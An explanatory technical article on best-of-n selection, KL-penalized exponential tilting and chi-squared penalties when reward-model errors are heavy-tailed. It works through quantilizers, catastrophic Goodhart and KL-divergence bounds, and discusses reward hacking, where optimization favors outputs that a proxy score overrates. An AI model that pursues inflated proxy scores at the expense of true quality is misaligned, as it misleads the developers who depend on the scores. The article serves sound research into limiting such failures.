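# Best-of-n selection, exponential tilting and chi-squared weights under heavy-tailed reward error

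## Proxy scores, errors and reweighting

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better outputs from a generative model without retraining it. A program draws n outputs from the model, scores each with some measure of quality, and returns the one with the highest score. Developers of language models use it to answer prompts, and some also train later models on the winning outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2 as an example of such training.

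The score is nearly always a proxy for what the developers want, so choosing the highest-scoring output also favors outputs that the score overrates. Training a model toward high scores has the same problem, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This penalty is commonly the KL divergence, though a more recent proposal uses the chi-squared divergence. Best-of-n selection and the two penalties behave very differently when a few outputs have enormous scoring errors.

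### True value, proxy score, proxy error

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer the school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. They scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and checked the top-scoring answer against each problem's known solution. As they drew more answers per problem, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent by 512 draws.

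The true value V of an answer measures what the experimenters want, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proxy score U is the number the reward model assigns to the answer. The proxy error X is the difference between them, so U = V + X. For example, a wrong answer that scores 3 has an error of 3. This notation follows *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

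That subtraction requires a common scale, which reward models do not provide. Yu and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean zero and unit variance; others might take logarithms or map the scores to the range from 0 to 1. The choice changes X and can make its largest values moderate or extreme. A strictly increasing transformation preserves the order of the answers, so it cannot change which of n answers best-of-n returns, but it can change the results under the two penalties.

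An error that adds 5 to every score does no damage, because it changes nothing under any of the three methods. The familiar harmful error, the first type listed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), gives an output with low true value a higher proxy score than the best output. Such errors can be hard to spot in an average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard measure of a reward model's quality, its mean squared error over the language model's ordinary outputs. An error of 30 on one output in 10,000 adds only 0.09 to that measure.

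The same paper gives best-of-n, for a single prompt, as a three-step procedure:

1. Draw n outputs independently from the base distribution.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

The base distribution π0, which many papers call the reference policy, is the distribution of outputs before any selection or optimization. An output's percentile rank u is the share of base outputs that score no higher than it does. When scores are continuous, u is uniform on [0, 1] under π0, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

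### Reweighting three outputs

Suppose the model can give only three answers to some prompt. A is an ordinary wrong answer, B is correct, and C is a wrong answer that the reward model scores far too high.

| Output | Base probability | V | X | U | Percentile rank u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

The average true value under the base distribution is 0.4, the chance of a correct answer.

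With n = 2, best-of-n returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.56. Dividing each new probability by the base probability gives the weights w (also called density ratios), which are 0.5 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.9 for C. Their average under the base distribution is always 1 because the new probabilities sum to 1. The general formula for best-of-n weights involves only n and the ranks.

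Weights also give a way to measure how far a rule has moved the distribution. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of log w under the new distribution. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-2 it comes to

0.25 × log 0.5 + 0.56 × log 1.4 + 0.19 × log 1.9 ≈ 0.14 nats.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the base distribution:

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.27.

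Some papers, including *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence. Without that factor, the paper's comparison of the two measures is that the KL divergence never exceeds the chi-squared divergence, while no similar bound holds in the other direction. The gap can be large because one plus the chi-squared divergence equals the average of w under the new distribution, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of w. An output with a weight of 1,000 enters the first average as 1,000 and the second as 6.9.

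An alternative to selection is to optimize under a KL penalty of strength β, choosing the distribution that maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the known closed-form solution, exponential tilting, which multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Their average under the base distribution is 3.60, and dividing by it gives weights of 0.28, 0.76 and 5.59.

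With the chi-squared penalty, the objective to maximize is the average proxy score minus half the chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives w = 1 + U − m, where m is a constant that makes the weights average 1. Here m is the base average of U, which is 0.7, and the weights are 0.3, 1.3 and 3.3. The weights increase linearly with the score. If the formula would give a negative weight, the optimum sets that weight to zero, and m changes so that the weights still average 1. In this example, reducing the penalty to a quarter of the divergence gives A a weight of 0, B a weight of 1.2 and C a weight of 5.2.

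| | Base | Best-of-2 | KL penalty, β = 1 | Half chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Weight of B | 1 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Weight of C | 1 | 1.9 | 5.59 | 3.3 |
| Probability of C | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 0.27 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| Average proxy score | 0.7 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 1.51 |
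| Average true value | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the three rules, because the settings are arbitrary. The KL column moved furthest from the base mainly because β = 1 is a weak penalty on this scale. Each rule multiplies the base probabilities by weights, and the average true value afterward depends on how much weight B and C each receive. The proxy score rose under all three rules, but the true value fell under one of them.

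### Light, exponential and heavy tails

C had an error of 3 and a base probability of 0.1. A real model has a vast number of possible outputs, and the important property is how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. The upper tail of X is the probability P(X > t) for large t, and three classes of tail are worth separating.

A light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, falls faster than every exponential. An exponential tail falls like exp(−λt) for some fixed rate λ. A heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential: formally, exp(ct) × P(X > t) grows without limit for every positive c, however small. Log-normal, Student-t and Pareto distributions all have heavy tails. (Kwa and colleagues divide distributions into heavy and light only, which puts the exponential case on the light side.)

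The decay of a Pareto-type tail is described by its tail index α, the power in P(X > t) ≈ t^(−α), up to a constant. A smaller α means more extreme values. At α = 2 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and at α ≤ 1 the mean is infinite too. For scores between 0 and 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses an index κ = 1/α, where α is the tail index of 1/(1 − score). A large κ therefore means that many outputs score close to 1, not that a few outputs have huge errors.

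The classes are much further apart than the names suggest:

| Distribution of X | Tail | P(X > 10) | Density at 10 divided by density at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | light | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 36,000 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | exponential | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.72 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | heavy | 0.01 | 1.33 |

In 256 draws, we would expect two or three Pareto errors above 10. The expected number is about 0.01 for exponential errors and effectively zero for normal errors.

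The last column shows how much a high score should change the chance that an answer is correct. Suppose an answer scores 11 and the error has the same distribution for correct and wrong answers. A correct answer needed an error of 10 to reach that score, and a wrong one needed 11. The score should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by the ratio of the error density at 10 to the density at 11. From the example's starting chance of 40 percent, the chance rises to above 99.9 percent with normal errors, 64 percent with exponential errors and only 47 percent with Pareto errors. At a score of 101, the Pareto ratio is 1.03 and the chance is 41 percent. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its classification of errors on this effect. It sorts distributions by how steeply the log-density falls far out in the tail. The steepness grows without limit for normal errors,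 approaches a constant for exponential-type errors, and approaches zero for heavy-tailed ones.

When a sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one term usually accounts for nearly all of it. Consider two independent draws that add up to 20. With standard normal draws, an even split of 10 and 10 is e^100 times as likely as a split of 0 and 20. With exponential draws, every split is equally likely, since exp(−x) × exp(−(20 − x)) is the same for all x. With Pareto draws at α = 2, a split of 1 and 19 has about 146 times the density of the even one. A heavy-tailed density falls slowly at large values, so one very large draw is more likely than two moderately large ones. The proxy score is the sum V + X, so if X has a heavy tail and V does not, a very large score almost always comes from a very large error.

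A language model with a limited output length can produce only finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point this out and call scores heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover. This definition also makes sense for best-of-n, because the result of a few hundred draws depends on the shape of the error over the range those draws can reach, not on the maximum far above it.

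Second, the arithmetic about scores of 11 assumed that errors do not depend on whether the answer is correct, and real errors may well depend on it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) drops this assumption and compares the upper score tails of correct and incorrect answers. By this comparison, best-of-n can deteriorate even with normally distributed scores if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough, so heavy tails are only one of several causes of failure.

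### The question

If the score of C in the three-output example rises from 3 to 30, best-of-2 still returns C with probability 0.19, because C already had the highest score. The KL penalty with β = 1 now puts all but about a trillionth of the probability on C, and the half chi-squared penalty puts all of it there. The average true value is 0.56 under best-of-2 and practically zero under the two penalties. Best-of-n is safe here only because n is small. It selects C whenever C is drawn, and the chance of drawing C at least once in n draws passes 99 percent at n = 44.

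If a few outputs have hugely overstated scores, the probability each rule gives them and the resulting average true value depend on the strength of the penalty, on n, and on how rare these outputs are compared with the size of their errors. In the extreme case, the average proxy score rises without limit while the average true value stays at its base level. Kwa and colleagues named this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

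## How best-of-n reweights outputs and how far it moves the distribution

In the three-output example, best-of-2 gave the outputs weights of 0.5, 1.4 and 1.9, and those weights stayed the same when C's score rose from 3 to 30. One formula, derived from the distribution of the largest of n random numbers, gives the weights for every n and every set of scores.

### The weight of an output at rank u

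Suppose the scores are continuous, so that an output drawn from the base distribution has a rank u that is uniform on [0, 1]. Best-of-n draws n such ranks and keeps the largest, because the highest score also has the highest rank. The largest of the n ranks is at most t only if all of them are at most t. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is t^n, and its derivative, n·t^(n−1), is the density of the winning rank. A single base draw has density 1 at every rank. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

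w(u) = n·u^(n−1).

With n = 10, the top-ranked output has a weight of 10 and the median output has a weight of 0.02. The weight passes 1 at a rank of about 0.77, so best-of-10 makes roughly the top 23 percent of outputs more likely and the rest less likely. With n = 100, only the top 4.5 percent become more likely.

The chance that the winner comes from the top share δ of outputs is 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is at most nδ. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1 percent (the exact figure is 47 percent). The same bound applies to reward errors confined to the top outputs. If two reward models order the outputs differently only within the top δ, the average true value under best-of-n differs between them by at most nδ times the range of V. In the previous section's example, one output in 10,000 has an error of 30. Best-of-100 returns that output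 at most 1 percent of the time, and raising the error to 30 million would not increase that chance.

### Discrete outputs and the cap of n

Text is discrete, so each output has a positive base probability and n draws may contain the same output twice. Let u⁻ be the share of base outputs that score strictly lower than y, while u, as before, is the share that score no higher. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns y when every draw scores no higher than y and at least one draw is y itself. The first condition alone has probability u^n, and the cases to subtract, in which every draw scores strictly lower, have probability (u⁻)^n. Beirami and colleagues derive this difference as the exact distribution of best-of-n. The base probability of y is u − u⁻, so the weight is

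w(y) = (u^n − (u⁻)^n) / (u − u⁻).

For output B in the example, u = 0.9 and u⁻ = 0.5, and the formula gives (0.81 − 0.25)/0.4 = 1.4.

Dividing out the difference of powers leaves a sum of n terms:

w(y) = u^(n−1) + u^(n−2)·u⁻ + … + (u⁻)^(n−1).

No term exceeds 1, so the weight never exceeds n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) factors the same expression as u^(n−1) times a correction between 1 and n. The correction is 1 for the worst output. For a good output that is individually rare, u⁻ is almost equal to u, so the correction is close to n and the weight is close to the one given by the continuous formula.

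A shorter argument for the cap doesn't use scores. Best-of-n can return y only if it draws y at least once. If each draw has probability p of being y, the chance of doing so in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. This bound applies to any way of choosing among the n draws, so the cap holds even if the reward model was trained to prefer bad answers.

If several outputs have the same score and the program chooses among tied draws at random, those outputs all have the same weight. The formula gives this weight when u − u⁻ is their combined base probability.

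### Only the order of the scores matters

The weight formula depends on the scores only through u and u⁻, which a strictly increasing rescaling leaves unchanged. Such a rescaling therefore preserves every weight and every distance computed from the weights, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. For example, best-of-100 assigns the same weights by rank to normal scores and to Pareto scores, because n alone determines the weight at each rank.

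Clipping is different because it gives all scores above the threshold the same value, which creates ties. If we clip the scores in the three-output example at 1, B and C tie at the top, and each gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5. The probability of C falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.56 to 0.60.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 30 points over the runner-up has the same effect as a lead of 0.3 points. It can't benefit from the size of a gap when the scores are accurate, or treat an implausibly high score as a warning.

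### Best-of-n as the optimum for log rank

Exponential tilting with log u as the score and β = 1/(n − 1) uses the multiplier exp(score/β) = exp((n − 1)·log u) = u^(n−1). The average of this multiplier under the base distribution is the integral of u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/n. Dividing by that average gives n·u^(n−1), the best-of-n weight. Best-of-n is therefore exactly the distribution that maximizes the average of log u minus 1/(n − 1) times the KL divergence. Sessa and colleagues derive this equivalence, and for discrete outputs they add a correction to the score that lies between 0 and log n/(n − 1), or at most 0.047 when n = 100.

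The value of log u is 0 for the top output, −0.69 for the median and −4.6 at the first percentile. Under the base distribution, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 regardless of the raw scores, because −log u exceeds t when u is below exp(−t), which happens with probability exp(−t). An output can improve on the median by at most 0.69, however high its raw score, but it can fall below the median without limit. Sessa and colleagues infer that this objective mostly discourages bad outputs, and they conjecture that it resists reward hacking (high proxy scores without real quality) better than the usual KL-penalized objective. The cap on the weights at a fixed n supports their view. But the KL penalty weakens as n grows, and its coefficient is only about 0.001 at n = 1,000.

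Tilting by log u differs from tilting by the raw score U. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the KL divergence between best-of-n and a raw-score tilt when all scores lie between −M and M. However, one factor in the bound grows with exp(2M/λ), where λ is the penalty strength, so the bound is of little use when a few scores are extreme.

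Sessa and colleagues used the log-rank objective to train a model whose single output imitates the winner of best-of-n. Training requires each output's rank, which they estimated by drawing more outputs for the same prompt and counting how many scored no higher. In a summarization experiment, they drew 16 per prompt. A count out of 16 can't distinguish the top 1 percent from the top 5 percent, and they note that errors in the estimated rank matter more as n increases. They therefore keep n small and repeat the training, starting each round from the previous round's model.

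Repeating best-of-n compounds the weights. An output from the original model has probability t of ranking below t. One round changes this probability to t^n and a second changes it to t^(n²), so applying best-of-n to the output of best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n². Ten perfect rounds with n = 2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, and the weights relative to the original model are capped at 1,024.

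### Best-of-n as a random cutoff

The second-highest of the n ranks also explains these weights. If that rank is c, the winner's rank is uniform between c and 1, because each rank was uniform before selection. Best-of-n is therefore equivalent to choosing a cutoff c at random and then drawing one output from the part of the base distribution that ranks above c.

The second-highest of n uniform ranks follows a Beta(n − 1, 2) distribution, with density n(n − 1)·c^(n−2)·(1 − c). Integration confirms the equivalence. A fixed cutoff c gives a weight of 1/(1 − c) to every output above it and 0 to every output below it. The average weight at rank u, over all cutoffs below u, is

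∫₀ᵘ n(n − 1)·c^(n−2)·(1 − c) · 1/(1 − c) dc = n·u^(n−1).

The fraction above the cutoff averages 2/(n + 1), so best-of-100 is roughly like a draw from the top 2 percent. The match is only approximate because the cutoff varies between runs. At n = 100, the cutoff is stricter than the top 1 percent in about 26 percent of runs, which makes the weight above it more than 100. The looser cutoffs in the other runs give lower weights, which bring the average down to 100 at the very top and to less everywhere else.

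### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers already knew of a selection rule with a fixed cutoff before language models made best-of-n common. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 for software agents whose utility function omits something people care about. One of her examples is an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Her quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and draws at random from the top fraction q by expected utility.

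Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the key property: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. From here the argument is the same for a quantilizer and for best-of-n. Let h(y) be any harm that is never negative. Its average after reweighting is the base average of w·h, and since w is at most n,

average harm under best-of-n ≤ n × average harm under the base distribution.

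For a quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction q of the base distribution, 1/q takes the place of n. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of drawing from the top 10 percent is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of drawing from the top 1 percent is at most 100 times.

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know what the harm is. For it to hold for every possible harm, the weights must be capped. If all the harm lies on a single output, the average harm is multiplied by that output's weight, so a weight above n would break the guarantee. Among all distributions with weights capped at 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs a weight of 1/q until the probabilities add up to 1. This is why Taylor could prove it optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

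The bound is informative only for failures that the base model produces less often than 1 time in n. If one base model output in a million reveals a password, best-of-100 reveals it at most once in 10,000 answers. If the base model gives wrong answers 30 percent of the time, the bound exceeds 100 percent at n = 4 and no longer limits the error rate.

It also needs a quantity with a lower limit. Carey works with true performance minus the proxy, which is −X here. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output by more than c, and the average of X under the base distribution is at most k. Then X + c is never negative, and we can treat it as a harm whose base average is at most k + c. Under a cap of n, its average is at most n(k + c), so the average of X is at most n(k + c) − c. The average true value is therefore at most n(k + c) − c below the average proxy score.

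Without a limit on underrating, the guarantee fails. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in 1,000 by M, underrates another one in 1,000 by M, and scores the rest correctly. The average error under the base distribution is 0 for every M. When M is large, best-of-100 returns the overrated output about 9.5 percent of the time and practically never returns the underrated one, so its average error is about 0.095·M, which grows without limit as M increases. Carey proves that without a limit on underrating, every strategy other than sampling from the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly.

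Carey's experiments only partly support quantilizers. In three simulated tasks (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game), he gave the agents a faulty reward and compared quantilizers with a plain imitator of human play and with a reinforcement learner. The reinforcement learners achieved a high proxy reward but poor true performance in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with the imitator, the quantilizer that used the top 1 percent of demonstrations was clearly better only in the hopping task, and quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied in theory only to pinball, and even there the agents only approximated a quantilizer, because they were neural networks trained on a few hundred games.

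Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The weights multiply across independent choices, as they do in best-of-n. A program that runs best-of-10 separately at each of five turns can make a particular conversation up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base model. If the harm comes only from the whole sequence, the bound on harm is also 100,000 times the base model's. Drawing ten complete conversations and choosing one would limit both factors to 10.

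### KL and chi-squared distance

For continuous scores, a change of variable gives both distances at once. The winning rank u is at most t with probability t^n, so s = u^n is uniform on [0, 1]. In terms of s, the winner's weight is

w = n·s^((n−1)/n),

which for large n is almost n·s. The weight of the output that best-of-n returns is thus spread nearly evenly between 0 and n.

The average of log s is −1, so averaging log w over the winners gives

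KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The average of s^((n−1)/n) is n/(2n − 1), so the winners' average weight is n²/(2n − 1), which is one more than the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

chi-squared = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

The largest log ratio is log n, the logarithm of the cap.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest log ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 2.303 | 4.26 |
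| 100 | 3.615 | 4.605 | 49.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 6.908 | 499.3 |

The KL divergence grows like log n and the chi-squared divergence like n/2. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence and multiplies the chi-squared divergence by ten. The distribution therefore appears to move much further when measured by chi-squared, though neither measure is more correct. Error bounds that use the chi-squared value also loosen much faster as n increases.

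The second and third columns always differ by less than 1 nat, because (n − 1)/n is less than 1. Under best-of-n, a moderate KL divergence therefore means that no output has an enormous weight. Other distributions with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats can have far larger weights, as exponential tilting of raw scores does when a few of those scores are extreme.

Mroueh gives formulas for several more measures. Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, is 0.25 at n = 2 and 0.95 at n = 100. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages −log w under the base distribution, is n − 1 − log n. At n = 100 it is 94.4 nats, compared with 3.6 in the usual direction. It is larger because low-ranked outputs are common under the base distribution, but best-of-n almost never selects them.

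Beirami and colleagues analyze a useful comparison, a procedure that draws outputs one at a time until one passes a fixed score threshold. If a share q of base outputs passes, the result is a q-quantilizer, the KL divergence is log(1/q), and the expected number of draws is 1/q. They also measure the win rate, the probability that the selected output outscores a fresh base output, with ties counted as half. For best-of-n with continuous scores, the win rate is n/(n + 1), since the fresh output has one chance in n + 1 of scoring highest among all n + 1 outputs.

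| | Best-of-100 | Top 1 percent | Top 2.7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Win rate on the proxy | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 99 | 36 |
| Expected draws | 100 | 100 | 37 |

When both methods have the same largest weight, the fixed cutoff wins more often than best-of-100 and moves further from the base. At the same KL divergence, best-of-100 wins slightly more often, which is why Beirami and colleagues prefer it, but its largest weight is nearly three times the cutoff's. Someone worried about one catastrophic output might reasonably prefer the cutoff, especially as it needs fewer draws. The win rate doesn't show which method is better, because it counts wins by proxy score.

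### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

For several years researchers quoted log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that did so, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper on summarization. They then give a counterexample in which a model produces either a good or a bad output, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2^(−n). As n grows, the probability of the good output approaches 1, and the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 0.693, from below. At n = 10 the true value is 0.685, but the formula gives 1.403, and at n = 1,000 it gives 5.909.

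The discrepancy exists because a discrete output occupies an interval of ranks, from u⁻ to u. The formula assumes that the weight n·v^(n−1) varies along this interval, but the output has only one weight, the average over the interval. The KL divergence is the base average of w·log w, which is convex in w, so replacing varying weights with their average cannot raise it. The KL formula is therefore an upper bound. The chi-squared formula is also an upper bound, because (w − 1)² is convex too. In the three-output example with n = 2, the true KL and chi-squared values were 0.14 and 0.27, and the formulas give 0.193 and 0.33.

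Mroueh reaches the bound by the data-processing inequality, the theorem that applying the same operation to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The steps are as follows:

1. Take n independent exponential variables. The KL divergence between the distribution of their maximum and that of a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.
2. Any score distribution is the result of applying some non-decreasing function to an exponential variable. Such a function preserves order, so it turns the maximum of the n variables into the highest of n scores. By the inequality, the divergence between the winning score and an ordinary score is no larger than in step 1.
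3. Go from scores back to outputs. This step assumes that outputs with a given score have the same distribution among winners as among base draws, which is true if the program breaks ties at random. The divergence again cannot increase.

The two are equal if every output has its own score, there are infinitely many outputs, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit doesn't meet the second condition because it has finitely many possible outputs. The data-processing inequality also applies to the other measures in Mroueh's table, so his formulas for them are upper bounds too.

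Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent base draws are identical, which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. The gap is negligible for long answers. For example, if no answer has a probability above one in a million, it is below 0.02 nats at n = 100. For short answers, the gap can be most of the formula's value. It grows like log(nε) once n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the base probability of the highest-scoring output. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about 20 draws on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with its own log-likelihood as the score.

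Since the formula overstates the distance, published plots of reward against KL divergence that rely on it make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base probability p of the output that best-of-n actually returned, which a language model can compute. With a = (1 − p)^n, the estimate is

a·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/p).

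The new formula is close to the old one when np is small and close to log(1/p) when np is large, and it never exceeds the old one. The conjecture that its average is never below the true KL divergence is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases.

One of the paper's constructed cases, relevant to rare outputs with extreme scores, is a model with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring output has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four split the remaining probability equally.

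| n | Chance of drawing the top output | True KL (nats) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 5.67 | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999 | 9.21 | 10.51 |

Up to a few hundred draws, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-highest-scoring output, and the KL divergence stays near log 4, or 1.39. It climbs steeply once n approaches 10,000 and the top-scoring output is selected more often. At n = 1,000, the estimator gives 1.39 when the second-highest-scoring output is selected and 5.91 when the top-scoring one is. Its average, 1.82, matches the true value, but nine runs in ten give the lower figure. If the reward model badly overrates the top-scoring output, a low and steady KL divergence over the first few hundred draws is no evidence that 10,000 draws would be safe.

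## Exponential tilting under extreme proxy errors

Unlike n, the penalty strength β does not by itself cap the weight of any output, because tilting depends on the raw scores. When the scores have a heavy upper tail, no distribution maximizes the penalized objective.

### Deriving the tilt

A developer who trains with a KL penalty is looking for the distribution π that maximizes

J(π) = (average of U under π) − β·KL(π‖π0),

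where KL(π‖π0) is the KL divergence of π from the base distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, solve this problem by rewriting the objective as a single KL divergence. The penalty is β times the average of log(π/π0) under π, and U equals β·log(exp(U/β)), so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β × (average under π of log[π / (π0·exp(U/β))]).

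The product π0·exp(U/β) sums to Z, the base average of exp(U/β). Dividing the product by Z gives a proper distribution, π_β, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the unique optimum. Its weights are w = exp(U/β)/Z, and its objective value is β·log Z. If the developer sets a KL budget instead of a penalty, the solution has the same form, with β chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget.

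The ratio of two weights is exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference between the two scores. At β = 1, the ratio is about 22,000 for a 10-point gap and about 485 million for a 20-point gap.

### Why a heavy tail leaves no optimum

The derivation assumes that Z is finite, but Z is infinite for any β when U has a heavy upper tail. Outputs that score above t contribute at least exp(t/β) × P(U > t) to Z, and with a heavy tail this product grows without limit as t increases. The product can still be small at a large t. With a Pareto tail at α = 2 and β = 100, it is 0.02 at t = 1,000, about 120 at t = 2,000 and about 2 × 10¹⁴ at t = 5,000.

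An infinite Z means that the penalized objective has no maximum, even under a very strong penalty. If we allow only outputs that score at most t, the same derivation gives a best value of β·log Z_t, where Z_t includes only the contributions of those outputs. As t rises, Z_t grows without limit, and so does the best value.

An exponential tail with rate λ is the borderline case. If P(U > t) = exp(−λt) and β > 1/λ, the tilted scores are also exponential, with the lower rate λ − 1/β. When λ = 1, the mean tilted score is 2 at β = 2, 11 at β = 1.1, and 101 at β = 1.01, and no optimum exists for β ≤ 1. Tilting a normal distribution with variance σ² raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its shape unchanged for any β > 0.

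A real model has finitely many outputs, so Z is finite, but the tilt can still abruptly shift most of the probability to one bad output as β falls. Suppose one output has a base probability of 10⁻⁸ and a score of 10,000, and all the others score close to 0. The tilt gives the extreme output a probability of 0.02 percent at β = 1,000, 15 percent at β = 600 and 99.9 percent at β = 400. Keeping this output rare requires β well above 600. But even at β = 600, a 10-point difference between two ordinary outputs changes their relative odds by less than 2 percent, so a penalty that strong also prevents nearly all useful selection.

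### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Kwa and colleagues ask more generally whether the average proxy score can be very high while the KL divergence is very small, and they find that the answer depends on the tail.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | A distribution of scores with a heavy upper tail and a finite mean | Another distribution exists with a mean above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen positive level |
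| Theorem 2 | A light-tailed distribution | A limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, which returns to the base mean as the divergence goes to zero |
| Theorem 3 | A language model whose scores satisfy Theorem 1 | A language model policy can achieve the result of Theorem 1 |
| Corollary 1 | Heavy-tailed U, light-tailed V | As the KL divergence goes to zero, average U can grow without limit while average V approaches a level no higher than the base level |
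| Theorem 4 | Light-tailed X and V, V without an upper limit, continuous U | Average V under the tilt grows without limit as β goes to zero |

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs the distribution from a constant c and a high threshold t. It multiplies the probabilities of all scores above t by one factor, so that they total c/t, and scales down the rest to compensate. This moves about c/t of the probability up by at least about t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

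Theorem 2 follows from the rewritten objective. Since J(π) is never above β·log Z,

average of U under π ≤ β·KL(π‖π0) + β·log Z

for every β. If Z is finite for even one β, a limit on the KL divergence limits the average score. For a heavy tail, the right-hand side is infinite at every β and the inequality gives no limit at all.

Theorem 3 covers language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proxy score depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies the probability of every text scoring above t by the same factor, and some set of next-token probabilities produces exactly this distribution over texts. The corollary then applies Theorem 2 to the true value V to show that if V has a light tail, a vanishing KL divergence can't move its average far. None of these results assumes that the error is independent of V.

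Theorem 4 requires the error X and the true value V to be independent. The paper's discussion lists this requirement, but the theorem's formal statement omits it. The multiplier is exp(X/β) × exp(V/β), and under independence the error factor cancels from V's distribution, which is then the same as if the developer had tilted by V directly. The theorem also requires Z to be finite for every β, which excludes exponential tails, even though the paper counts them as light.

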